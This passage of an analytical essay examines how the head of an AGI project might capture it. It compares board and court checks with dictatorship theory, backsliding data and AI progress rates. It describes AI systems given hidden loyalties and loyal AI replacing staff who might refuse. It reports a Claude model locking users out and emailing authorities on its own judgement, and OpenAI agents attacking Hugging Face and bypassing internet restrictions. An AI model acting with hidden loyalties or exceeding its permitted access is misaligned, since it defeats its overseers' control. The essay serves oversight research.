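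For a coalition of a given size, a larger selectorate makes supporters more loyal. A challenger can promise defectors a place in the next coalition but may prefer other people once in power. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place is *W*/*S*. Suppose a supporter expects to receive 100 over the coming years by staying loyal. In a party of 1,000 members whose leader needs ten of them, a defector has a 1 percent chance of keeping that income, so the challenger has to offer 99 up front to compensate. On a board of seven where four votes decide, the chance is 57 percent and the challenger has to offer only 43.

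That suggests a chief executive's supporters on a board should be easy to win over. But boards of large companies dismiss only about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. One reason may be that most boards have no challenger ready to take over, whereas the model always includes one. The model also gives every member of the coalition equal weight, but in an AGI project, the one person who understands the training system could matter more than three directors.

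OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they weren't formally part of the selectorate, yet the directors couldn't keep a new leader in place without them. *W*, the size of the winning coalition, should therefore be a count of the people whose cooperation the leader actually needs, with the charter only as a starting point. According to the theory, a leader who wants to secure a small coalition will probably hand out private goods, so an auditor could look for unusual share grants or special access to unreleased models. Generous pay has many innocent explanations, though, especially when competitors keep trying to hire the same people.

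### How a ruler escapes his allies

Selectorate theory explains why supporters stay loyal to a leader, but a leader can also come to need fewer of them. Svolik studies how this happens in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He looked at 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process, and could determine how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of those 303, or about 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

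So the people closest to a dictator are usually the ones who bring him down. But these figures are shares of the dictators who fell irregularly, so they don't measure how likely a given dictator is to fall. They also exclude leaders who lost a vote in a ruling body, the closest equivalent to a chief executive losing a board vote.

A dictator usually starts out as the first among equals, restrained only by allies who could depose him if he tried to take more than his share. But a rebellion might fail, and a small chance of failure may be enough to make the allies accept a small loss. Suppose each ally would lose 2 by accepting the dictator's first power grab and 20 in a failed rebellion. If a rebellion has a 15 percent chance of failing, the expected loss from rebelling is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so the allies accept the grab. The dictator now controls more of the government, and the chance of failure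 rises to 25 percent. The expected loss from rebelling is now 5, so he can take more than twice as much as last time without provoking a rebellion.

If the allies had known what was coming, they would have rebelled at the start, because the losses add up to more than 3. But they may not know, and each grab could plausibly be the last. Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy if the allies can still threaten the ruler, and an established autocracy if they no longer can. He expects few rulers to get from the first to the second. Those who do usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. For example, a stroke killed Stalin, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

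This is close to the "small steps" claim in the backsliding template, but the mechanism is different. Voters miss small steps because they look technical, while a dictator's allies may understand exactly what he is doing and still find it too risky to stop him. An auditor who finds that all the directors are well informed therefore still needs to find out what they would risk by acting.

Formal institutions can help restrain a leader. If a ruling committee meets regularly under fixed rules, its members can see sooner when the leader breaks them, and they are less likely to start a fight over a misunderstanding. But Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that such institutions can share power only if the allies could credibly rebel. Even a safety committee that meets every week and keeps careful records may be unable to restrain a project leader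 whom nobody could remove.

### Which allies manage to hold on

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, argue that allies are better able to restrain a dictator the more united they were before taking power. A disciplined party or army can bargain with him as a single body, much as a labour union does with an employer. If the allies are split into rival factions, he can deal with them one at a time, and when he excludes one, the others are more likely to take its share than to defend it.

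The main example is Islam Karimov, who became the Communist leader of Uzbekistan shortly before independence. He had no power base of his own. The country's regional clans backed him because they distrusted each other, and their leaders thought of him as a puppet. In 1991 he banned the Communist Party, through which the clans had controlled jobs and money. He then abolished the office of vice president, which his most dangerous rival held, and had some of the rival's allies arrested. The other clans did nothing. In 1998 he dismissed the most powerful clan leader, Ismoil Jurabekov, but reinstated him after an attempt on Karimov's life that people attributed to Jurabekov. Karimov dismissed him for good in 2004 and stayed in power until his own death in 2016.

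Jurabekov got his job back because Karimov believed he was dangerous. The clans that couldn't make a similar threat ended up with a smaller share, but they kept supporting Karimov because that was better than being excluded from his circle.

To test the idea beyond one country, Geddes and colleagues scored how far each dictator had concentrated power each year. They used eight signs, such as whether he personally controlled the security police, whether he chose the members of the party's executive committee, and whether that committee had become a rubber stamp. Among the first dictators of their regimes, those who scored in the top third during their first three years stayed in office for an average of 14.7 years, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third.

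This difference is a reason to look closely at the early years, when the leader still needs everyone's cooperation. It can't prove that concentrating power early kept these leaders in office, because a leader who was already strong would find it easier both to concentrate power and to stay in office. Geddes and colleagues find that concentrated power makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones collapse sooner, so a dictator can protect himself while weakening the organisation that brought him to power.

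Several of the signs apply to an AGI project with little adjustment. An auditor can ask who can appoint and dismiss senior staff, whether the chief executive personally picks the head of security, and when the board last rejected something the chief executive wanted. It would be a mistake to combine the answers into a score and compare it with a dictator's, because many chief executives choose their own senior staff and nobody has tested whether the same signs predict capture in a company.

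How resources are spread within the group also matters. Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain in *How Dictatorships Work* that officers can threaten a military ruler because they each command soldiers and weapons. The nearest equivalents in an AGI project are the computers and the model weights. If several executives each control part of these, the leader has to consult them. If one office controls all of them, the others may have only their votes and have to hope that somebody enforces the result.

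### A better template than backsliding, up to a point

These theories fit the inside of an AGI project better than the backsliding template does. They describe a handful of people who know each other, share in the profits and could remove the leader if they agreed to, and they don't require an electorate. They also explain why such people might do nothing for years even if they are neither ignorant nor corrupt.

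The comparison is weaker when it comes to force. Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, models a world where political influence needs a credible threat of violence behind it and no independent authority can make a dictator keep his promises. A company's directors can go to a judge instead of fighting. If four of the seven have properly voted to dismiss the chief executive, the court can order him to leave. As long as the host state's courts work and the company has to obey them, an alliance of directors should be able to restrain a leader more easily than a group of generals could. If the project grew strong enough to ignore the courts, it would look much more like a dictatorship.

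The stakes are also lower in a company than in a dictatorship. About 20 percent of dictators go to jail or are killed by their enemies within a year of losing office, and another 20 percent flee abroad, according to Geddes and colleagues. A chief executive usually leaves with a fortune, and his opponents have less to fear if they fail. They can also quit more safely than a dictator's ministers can, though that makes it easier to leave than to stay and try to stop him.

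The theories of Svolik and of Geddes and her co-authors explain how colleagues restrain one ambitious person. They are not much help if the leader's allies want the same thing as the leader, and capture can also mean that a small group takes control together. If Anthropic's seven co-founders, who vote jointly, are as united as a disciplined party, they are well placed to stop one of their number from taking over, but equally well placed to act together against everyone else. An auditor who is worried about one person should welcome such unity, but if the worry is the group itself, the auditor should want to know who outside it can block its decisions.

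The backsliding template better explains how leaders justify each step to outsiders, while theories of rule by a few better explain why insiders let it happen. Both can apply to the same project at the same time. But both assume that the leader will always need the cooperation of many people, even if the coalition at the top is small. A dictator with ten allies, for example, still depends on an army and a tax office whose staff could stop work.

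### If the leader no longer needs people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about what happens if seizing power no longer requires many people's cooperation. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as cyber offence, weapons development and political strategy, and describes three ways such AI could increase the risk of a coup.

An institution's leaders might replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Soldiers and officials have often refused to carry out illegal orders. Leaders wouldn't have to win over an AI workforce that simply followed instructions, and a strike would have less effect if AI could do the strikers' work.

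An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve a government or company while really serving one person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this, since they have the most control over how the systems are made. Doing it secretly would be very difficult with the AI of early 2025, but much easier if AI systems did most of the development work and few people were left to notice.

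The remaining risk is that only a few executives or officials could use the most capable systems, which would give them better advice and tools than anyone who might want to stop them. Access could be restricted for good reasons, because some capabilities are too dangerous to release.

Loyal AI reduces the number of people who have to act and the number of witnesses. If the AI's loyalty is hidden, the remaining witnesses may not understand what they see. Exclusive access doesn't reduce the number of people needed, but it makes them less able to judge what the leader is asking of them. An auditor could therefore have reason to worry even if the number of staff hasn't fallen.

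Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but says a leader couldn't single-handedly remove government oversight or terms of service that a developer enforces technically. It also thinks other powerful people would resist losing their access to information or their say in decisions, and that a safeguard is harder to abolish if it imposes little burden and everyone understands its purpose. Some leaders might never try to seize power unless they had an easy opportunity, so even a removable safeguard could prevent an attempt.

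That last argument is good, and it fits Svolik's allies, who lose by letting a ruler gradually grow strong. The claim about terms of service needs qualifying. A contract between an AI company and a government restrains the government, which can't rewrite it alone, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed that a government can still punish a company for refusing to change its terms. The contract also doesn't restrain the company's own chief executive, who doesn't need a customer's permission to use the company's systems. Government oversight is more relevant than such a contract to capture from inside the project.

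### How likely some forecasters think it is

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its members' guesses of the probability that the chief executive of an AI company uses AI to become a dictator. The guesses range from 2 to 20 percent and assume that AI systems don't take control from humans. The overall probability is the guess multiplied by the chance that this assumption holds, so someone who put that chance at 50 percent would get 1 to 10 percent. The group thinks the probability is higher if it includes takeovers by several people acting together.

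These are informed judgements, but they vary tenfold among colleagues who work on the question together, which suggests there is little to base them on. They also concern ruling a country, which is much more than capturing a company, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how likely capture is at a particular project.

The group published the guesses with a fictional scenario, which further assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that other people can't reliably check those goals. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive wants power. AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what an AI's goals are, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him either. An AI that secretly served him would look almost the same from outside as one that was only using him, and the group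 hopes that this might deter a leader who thought about it carefully.

The group also believes that a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. It recommends starting with early transparency about what happens inside AI companies. It is unclear whether governments will be concerned enough in time.

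### AI systems that refuse

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to cooperate, one response is to build AI that would also refuse. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow certain rules, including obeying the law and refusing to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. It also recommends putting these rules in model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

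Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic writes there that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the help of many others. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instead promises not to allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Because this promise concerns the company's own conduct, it protects better against misuse by customers than against misuse by the company's leaders.

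Copies of a model that can refuse orders give less protection than the same number of employees who are each as likely to refuse. The copies have the same training and will tend to make the same decision, so a hundred of them count as roughly one person for this purpose, while employees decide individually even if they influence each other. If each of a hundred independent employees had a 5 percent chance of refusing, there would be only a 0.6 percent chance that all of them complied. A single model would have to refuse about 99.4 percent of the time to give the same protection. However, training could make a model much more willing to refuse than an employee who is afraid of losing their job. Using models from several developers would also help, as long as they hadn't all learned the same mistakes.

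Recognising what to refuse is also difficult. Lobbying is legal, and looking for weaknesses in a computer system is part of protecting it. A model that sees one request at a time may be unable to detect that the request is part of a larger plan. Forethought therefore recommends that developers also keep records of how people use their models and review those records for patterns, and that models alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

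In tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 often took drastic action when testers showed it serious wrongdoing by its user and told it to take initiative. For example, it locked the user out of a system or emailed journalists and law enforcement. So a model can report wrongdoing as well as refuse to help with it. But these tests weren't about the company's own leaders seizing power, and a model that goes to the police on its own judgement will sometimes be wrong. People may reasonably hesitate to give AI systems that discretion, particularly in a constitutional crisis where even judges disagree about what is legal.

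More informative tests would put a model in many situations where someone with real authority in the company asked for help with an illegitimate step. Forethought wants several independent groups to run such tests, and it wants developers to publish how well their models follow the rules. The results would apply only to the model tested. Developers also have versions with few safety restrictions for their own research, and Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one, so an auditor has to find out which version the company's leaders use.

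The main weakness of model specs is that the developer writes them and trains the models to follow them. A chief executive who controls both the writing and the training can change the rule about refusing the chief executive, but no one at the company can edit an employee's conscience. In the inventory of checks, a model spec therefore belongs with the company's published policies unless a law or contract requires it.

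The rule is harder to change if changing it takes the cooperation of more people. The developer could be required to get a trust or a regulator to agree before altering that part of the document, and different teams could control different stages of training. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. Anyone with a copy of the fingerprint could then check whether the model had been altered since, though not whether it had been trained honestly.

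## Comparing the speed of erosion with the speed of the checks

Requiring more people to agree to a change also slows leaders down, which gives overseers time to object. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast leaders can remove the checks, how fast the checks can respond, and how fast the project's AI improves. Hungarians took sixteen years to vote out Viktor Orbán, and they could still do it because he never became strong enough to ignore an election. The head of an AGI project might become strong enough to ignore a board or a court.

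For each check, an auditor can estimate when the leaders will have disabled it and when the project will be able to defy it. The check is useful only if someone can notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the earlier of those two dates.

Suppose a five-member safety committee can block releases by majority vote. The chief executive replaces one member now, another in four months and a third in eight, which leaves eight months to save the committee. A board that meets every three months and usually needs two meetings to act would finish in month six. A lawsuit that took two years would finish sixteen months too late. If the chief executive replaced all three members at once, the board could still reverse the change, but it would need to do so before the next release, which it might be unable to undo.

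### How long backsliding takes in states

V-Dem's researchers call a substantial and sustained decline in democracy "autocratization", a term that covers coups as well as backsliding. Their Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset records when each decline began and ended. A country counts as in an episode once its score on a 0-to-1 democracy index has changed by at least 0.1.

More than half of today's democracies have had no such decline since 1994. But democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of the 99 episodes of decline that V-Dem counts as starting in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Checks therefore rarely stop a decline before democracy breaks down. Countries more often lose their democracy and then regain it, which happened in 46 percent of the episodes. In these cases the decline stopped after about four years on average, and the recovery began after about six, roughly one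 electoral cycle.

As of January 2025, no democracy that had declined for more than a decade and broken down had returned to its previous level, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary may become another exception, but it will take years to find out how much its new government restores.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) covers 204 finished episodes of decline between 1900 and 2022, including ones that began in autocracies. In 98 of them, or 48 percent, a recovery began within five years of the decline's end. In those 98, the decline lasted 2.9 years on average, followed by 2.4 years of little change and 3.7 years of recovery. The last two stages together took 6.1 years, about twice as long as the decline.

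These averages probably make a typical decline look shorter than it is, because they leave out the countries that never recovered. They also mix elected leaders who removed checks with military coups and wartime occupations. Denmark's democracy, for example, collapsed in 1940 and recovered by 1946, but that is little evidence of how fast a court or a parliament can stop an elected leader.

The United States is the fastest recent case. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). A comparable decline took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the election part of the 2025 score still reflects the 2024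 vote.

The component that fell furthest measures how well the legislature constrains the president. It dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, although Congress kept its legal powers. Nord and colleagues describe a Republican-controlled Congress that largely stopped using them. Erosion of this kind can be very fast because nobody has to pass a law or wait for a seat to open. A company's board could fail in the same way, with no change to its bylaws, if a majority of its directors decided in one week that they couldn't do without the chief executive.

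The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. But winning in court doesn't always settle a dispute. After the Supreme Court ruled against some of President Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different legal provision. A court that takes months to rule may have to start again if the leader can find another legal basis in a day.

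Fast attacks can also provoke fast responses. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Legislators got past soldiers into the parliament building and voted to end it within about three hours. Everyone could see what he was doing, and the constitution already gave parliament the power to stop it. A chief executive who dismissed an entire safety committee overnight might meet similar resistance if the other directors had an equally simple way to overrule the decision.

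### Recoveries that do not last

Removing the leader may not restore the checks. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. It counted a recovery as enduring if the country kept its regained level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82 percent of recoveries endured. Since then, only Mali's and Malawi's have, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

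The test is demanding, because a country can fail it by slipping below the level it regained and still be a democracy. Each period also had only about twenty recoveries. But the results are a good reason not to treat a leader's removal as the end of the problem.

Bianchi and colleagues give three explanations, two of which carry over to companies. One is that the old leader's appointees and laws remain. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the Constitutional Tribunal it had packed then obstructed the new government's attempts to depoliticise the media. Replacing such appointees lawfully is slow, while breaking the rules to remove them faster weakens respect for the law. The other explanation is that the winners may want to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema campaigned in 2021 for government bound by rules, but his government then prevented opposition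 parties from organising.

A company could be easier to repair than a state, since a new board can rescind its predecessor's resolutions in one meeting. But the senior staff the old chief executive chose would still be there, as might AI systems trained to favour that person. The new chief executive would also have little reason to give up the power to overrule the safety committee. An auditor should therefore estimate how long it would take to restore the checks, as well as to dismiss the leader. In Nord and colleagues' data on states, democracy took about six years to return to its old level after the decline ended.

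### How fast a project's checks can respond

Many corporate boards meet about once a quarter, though they can usually call a special meeting within days. OpenAI's directors needed an afternoon to dismiss Sam Altman. The slow part comes before the meeting, when directors have to learn what is happening and persuade each other that it is serious.

Courts vary much more in speed. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI took 21 months from filing to verdict. But Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon's measures within a month of the federal ban, and when Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge scheduled the trial for that October. Courts can decide much faster when a claimant asks a judge to preserve the current situation or answer one narrow question than when a jury has to review ten years of emails.

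Legislation is usually slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislatures can act within days, but only if most members agree that there is an emergency.

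To compare these delays with AI progress, an auditor needs a measure of how fast AI improves. A common one is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In later estimates, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

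If the doubling time is *d*, the horizon grows over a period *T* by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

With a doubling time of four months, typical delays look like this:

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | 1 month | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Interval between quarterly board meetings | 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| Lawsuit | 2 years | 6 | 64 times |
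| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | about 40 months | about 10 | about 1,000 times |
| Erosion as slow as Serbia's | 8 years | 24 | about 17 million times |

The results depend heavily on the doubling time. Over a two-year lawsuit, the horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, but nearly 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

The upper end of the trend is also hard to measure. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Doubling a 16-hour horizon 24 times gives about 134,000 working years, which isn't a meaningful forecast. The last row of the table shows only that a dominant project is very unlikely to stay recognisably the same during an erosion that takes eight years.

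### Why task length is not power

An AI system with a time horizon 64 times as long doesn't give its owner 64 times as much power. METR's tasks mostly involve software, but a chief executive trying to escape a board's control may need to win over a director, which takes other skills. Many sources of power, such as money, chips, votes, weapons and loyal staff, also don't double every four months.

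Power is also relative, so the size of a project's lead may matter more than the pace of progress. If every developer's horizon doubled together, the leading project would be no more powerful relative to its competitors, though all of them might become more powerful relative to the courts. A project six months ahead is 1.5 doublings ahead, which makes its horizon about 2.8 times as long as its rivals'.

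A success rate of 50 percent is also much too low for some purposes. If a plan has five independent steps and the AI has an even chance of completing each, the whole plan succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Such a low rate matters little for software that someone can test and fix, but it might deter a leader who gets only one attempt at defying a court.

Doublings are still useful for showing when an earlier judgement is too old to rely on. If a board approved the chief executive's sole control of an internal system two years ago, it was judging a system with a small fraction of today's horizon, and the directors should ask whether they would approve that control again. A better measure of the third clock would list specific things the project can't do yet, such as operating its data centres without its own engineers, and estimate when it will be able to do them.

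### Whether AI research could speed itself up

A four-month doubling time may shorten if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, because better systems could produce still better ones sooner. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what might happen after AI has fully automated this research, assuming the number of chips stays the same.

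In a simplified version of the model, the crucial number is *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the easiest improvements come first. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last. A doubling time that starts at four months would fall to two after six doublings, and those six would take about 18 months instead of 24. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows down.

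Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that such a feedback loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time. Nobody has observed *r* in a fully automated laboratory, so these figures are informed guesses.

In September 2026, more than twenty leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the pace of AI development. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that the paper cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months.

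The evidence doesn't show that a strong loop is already running. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress, and in September 2026 Cunningham and co-authors also argued against a present loop. But Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

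Both of Anthropic's findings can be true. Suppose the 26 percent had taken 26 percent of the researchers' time, and Claude could now do it instantly. The remaining work would still take 74 percent of the time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to eliminate half of the time. (It could also help people with the work they still lead, which this calculation ignores.)

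The absence of a twofold acceleration is therefore good evidence about 2026 but weak evidence about 2028. Waiting for one could also use up much of the time available to respond. If an auditor needs six months of data to confirm that an acceleration is sustained, and the doubling time has fallen to two months, three doublings will have occurred before the auditor reports it.

### Speeding up the checks

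Forethought's Rose Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not carry over to a world in which leaders command huge, fast AI workforces. One possible response is to give the overseers AI too. Hadshar supports tools that help people make sense of events, and wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems.

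AI could shorten some of the work that checks do. Suppose a two-year lawsuit consists of fourteen months of collecting documents and preparing arguments, and ten months of hearings, deliberation and waiting for a court date. If AI cut the fourteen months to one, the case would still take eleven months. The project's time horizon would grow about sevenfold during the case instead of 64-fold, which is an improvement but still leaves the court far behind.

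There are good reasons for some of the remaining delay. The accused need time to answer, and directors need time to find out whether they can trust each other. If a court ruled within an hour based on an AI-written summary, whoever controlled the summary could control the ruling.

Overseers may also have to use the project's own AI, and probably an older version than the one its leaders use. Hadshar expects the pace of events to force people to rely on AI systems to decide what deserves their attention. A board whose AI assistant comes from the company it oversees needs some way to check the assistant, such as a second model from another developer. Hadshar also points out that tools that help overseers coordinate could help plotters do the same.

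Boards can gain more from changing what triggers a meeting than from meeting more often. If the doubling time is four months, three quarters of a doubling happens between quarterly meetings, but if it falls to one month, three doublings do. Directors would then have to meet about every 23 days to keep pace. They could instead meet before every large training run and whenever a test shows that a system has gained a capability on an agreed list. This rule adapts to the pace of progress, but it works only if the chief executive can't decide what counts as a new capability.

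Rapid progress may also hinder a leader who wants to capture the project. Replacing directors takes time because their terms must end or they must agree to leave. If AGI arrived in two years, a leader who needed five years to fill the board with allies would still face most of the original directors. This would help protect the project if the leader still needed the board's cooperation. But if loyal AI systems could replace the staff who carry out the board's decisions, the leader might not need to capture the board.

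### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow the third clock. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then put a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

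In September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI responded with a much broader pause that covered training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The pauses are strong evidence that developers have some choice about their pace. A dominant project should find it even easier to pause because it has a larger lead. But a complete two-week pause would delay progress by only about a ninth of a doubling, so it would do little to help someone whose lawsuit takes two years.

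These pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone can slow a leader who doesn't want to slow down. The companies' leaders decided what to pause and when to resume, and they were responding to AI systems that had misbehaved, not to accusations against themselves. Company policy also binds them only loosely. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

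A pause also doesn't stop leaders from eroding the checks on them. A chief executive can replace directors while the chips are idle, and might even cite the pause as proof of good character. A pause constrains the leaders only if someone else can order it and keep it in force. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can hold back a model's release, but an auditor would also want to know whether it can stop a training run, since leaders could use a powerful model internally without releasing it.

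### When slow erosion becomes permanent

A leader can escape the checks on their power even if they erode them slowly enough for others to respond. For example, the chief executive of an AGI project might bring in friendlier directors one at a time over five years. Shareholders could still replace the board at any point in those years, so they are under little pressure to act in any particular month. If the project then gains a decisive strategic advantage, it can defy any court or government, and nobody can replace the board any longer, even though the board is no weaker than it was the month before.

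In states, the chance to reverse backsliding usually fades over years. In Hungary, it lasted at least sixteen years. Hadshar gives two reasons why AI-enabled power might last much longer. First, a single dominant power would have no rivals, whereas Nazi Germany lost a war to rival powers and the Soviet Union fell partly because it was competing with countries that worked better. Second, if several powers remained, AI systems might enforce a deal between them forever, though she thinks it is unclear whether that is technically possible.

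Waiting for better evidence is riskier when erosion can become irreversible quickly. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance each month that it does. Waiting a year then carries a risk of about 2 percent, which may be worth taking to avoid dismissing an innocent leader. If the monthly chance is 3 percent, the risk over a year is about 31 percent. Both monthly figures are invented, and an auditor won't know the true one, but it probably rises as the project approaches the point where it no longer needs its staff, its suppliers or the host state's permission.

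Acting early is also risky, because a board that treats every new appointment as an emergency will soon lose its credibility. Directors can reduce this risk by starting with steps that are easy to undo. If they suspect that a chief executive is weakening the safety committee, they could freeze its membership and require a second signature for access to the most capable internal systems while they investigate. A month's freeze would prevent a dishonest leader from completing the change in the meantime, with little harm to an honest one.

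## Judging what outsiders would see

A board can freeze the membership of a safety committee only if it knows that somebody is changing it. Some erosion of safeguards is hidden from everyone outside the project, and an auditor needs access to find it. Even when a step is visible, it can be hard to interpret, so an auditor also needs context, such as the reason for the step and what happened to other safeguards at the same time.

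Most steps in the backsliding template are public. Governments publish laws because people can't obey laws they haven't seen, and parties and foreign observers watch elections. Viktor Orbán added judges to Hungary's constitutional court openly, even if his critics couldn't prove that he was packing it.

A company's decisions are private unless a law or contract requires otherwise. A listed American company generally has four business days to announce that a director has left or that the board has amended the bylaws. OpenAI, which hasn't listed, has no such duty, though it has promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance. A leader who wanted to escape oversight unobserved would probably start by changing who may use the company's best internal model or who reads the safety team's reports, because no stock exchange rule requires a company to announce either.

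### Disagreement about what is happening in states

Even with so much in public view, researchers disagree about how much backsliding there is. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng pointed out that the evidence of a worldwide decline relies heavily on experts' judgements, such as whether an election was free and fair. They looked instead at facts that different people should record the same way, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, whether opposition parties may run, whether constitutions limit leaders' terms, and how many journalists are in jail.

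"Measuring Democratic Backsliding" found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Ruling parties lost about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen slightly. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail than before, but killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

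Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Years of news about backsliding may have led the experts to score more harshly, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that don't show up in the counts. They think harsher scoring explains at least some of the gap. They don't dispute that Hungary and Venezuela backslid.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues from V-Dem, the project that produces many of the expert scores, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that a measure can be easy to agree on and still be misleading. They observe that if democracy were defined as having "democratic" in a country's name, everyone would code countries identically and North Korea would qualify. Term limits are a more realistic example. Rafael Correa abolished them in Ecuador to seek another term, while Recep Tayyip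 Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power.

Knutsen and colleagues also checked V-Dem's data for signs that its experts had become more pessimistic in general. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries and improved in 11, while more than a hundred showed no clear change. If the experts had all become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen more evenly across countries. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the experts had changed their earlier scores, and those who did weren't systematically harsher.

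In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) then ran an experiment on 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked a random half about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. Those experts rated their country's trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those asked the worldwide question first were, however, more negative about whether local restaurants had improved (0.63, compared with 0.71). So the experts were suggestible, but apparently less so about their own subject. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because changing the order of two questions can't remove the influence of ten years of reading bad news.

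Little and Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of their critics had disputed the election figures. They ask why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders aren't staying in power longer. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) takes a middle position, finding that backsliding began later and was milder than some expert indices suggest.

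The dispute is mostly about world averages, so it doesn't undermine the Hungarian case. But an auditor of an AGI project has to choose between the same two methods, and both work less well in a company. Little and Meng can check the experts' judgments against the results of hundreds of elections. A chief executive keeping the job is much weaker evidence, because boards rarely dismiss chief executives.

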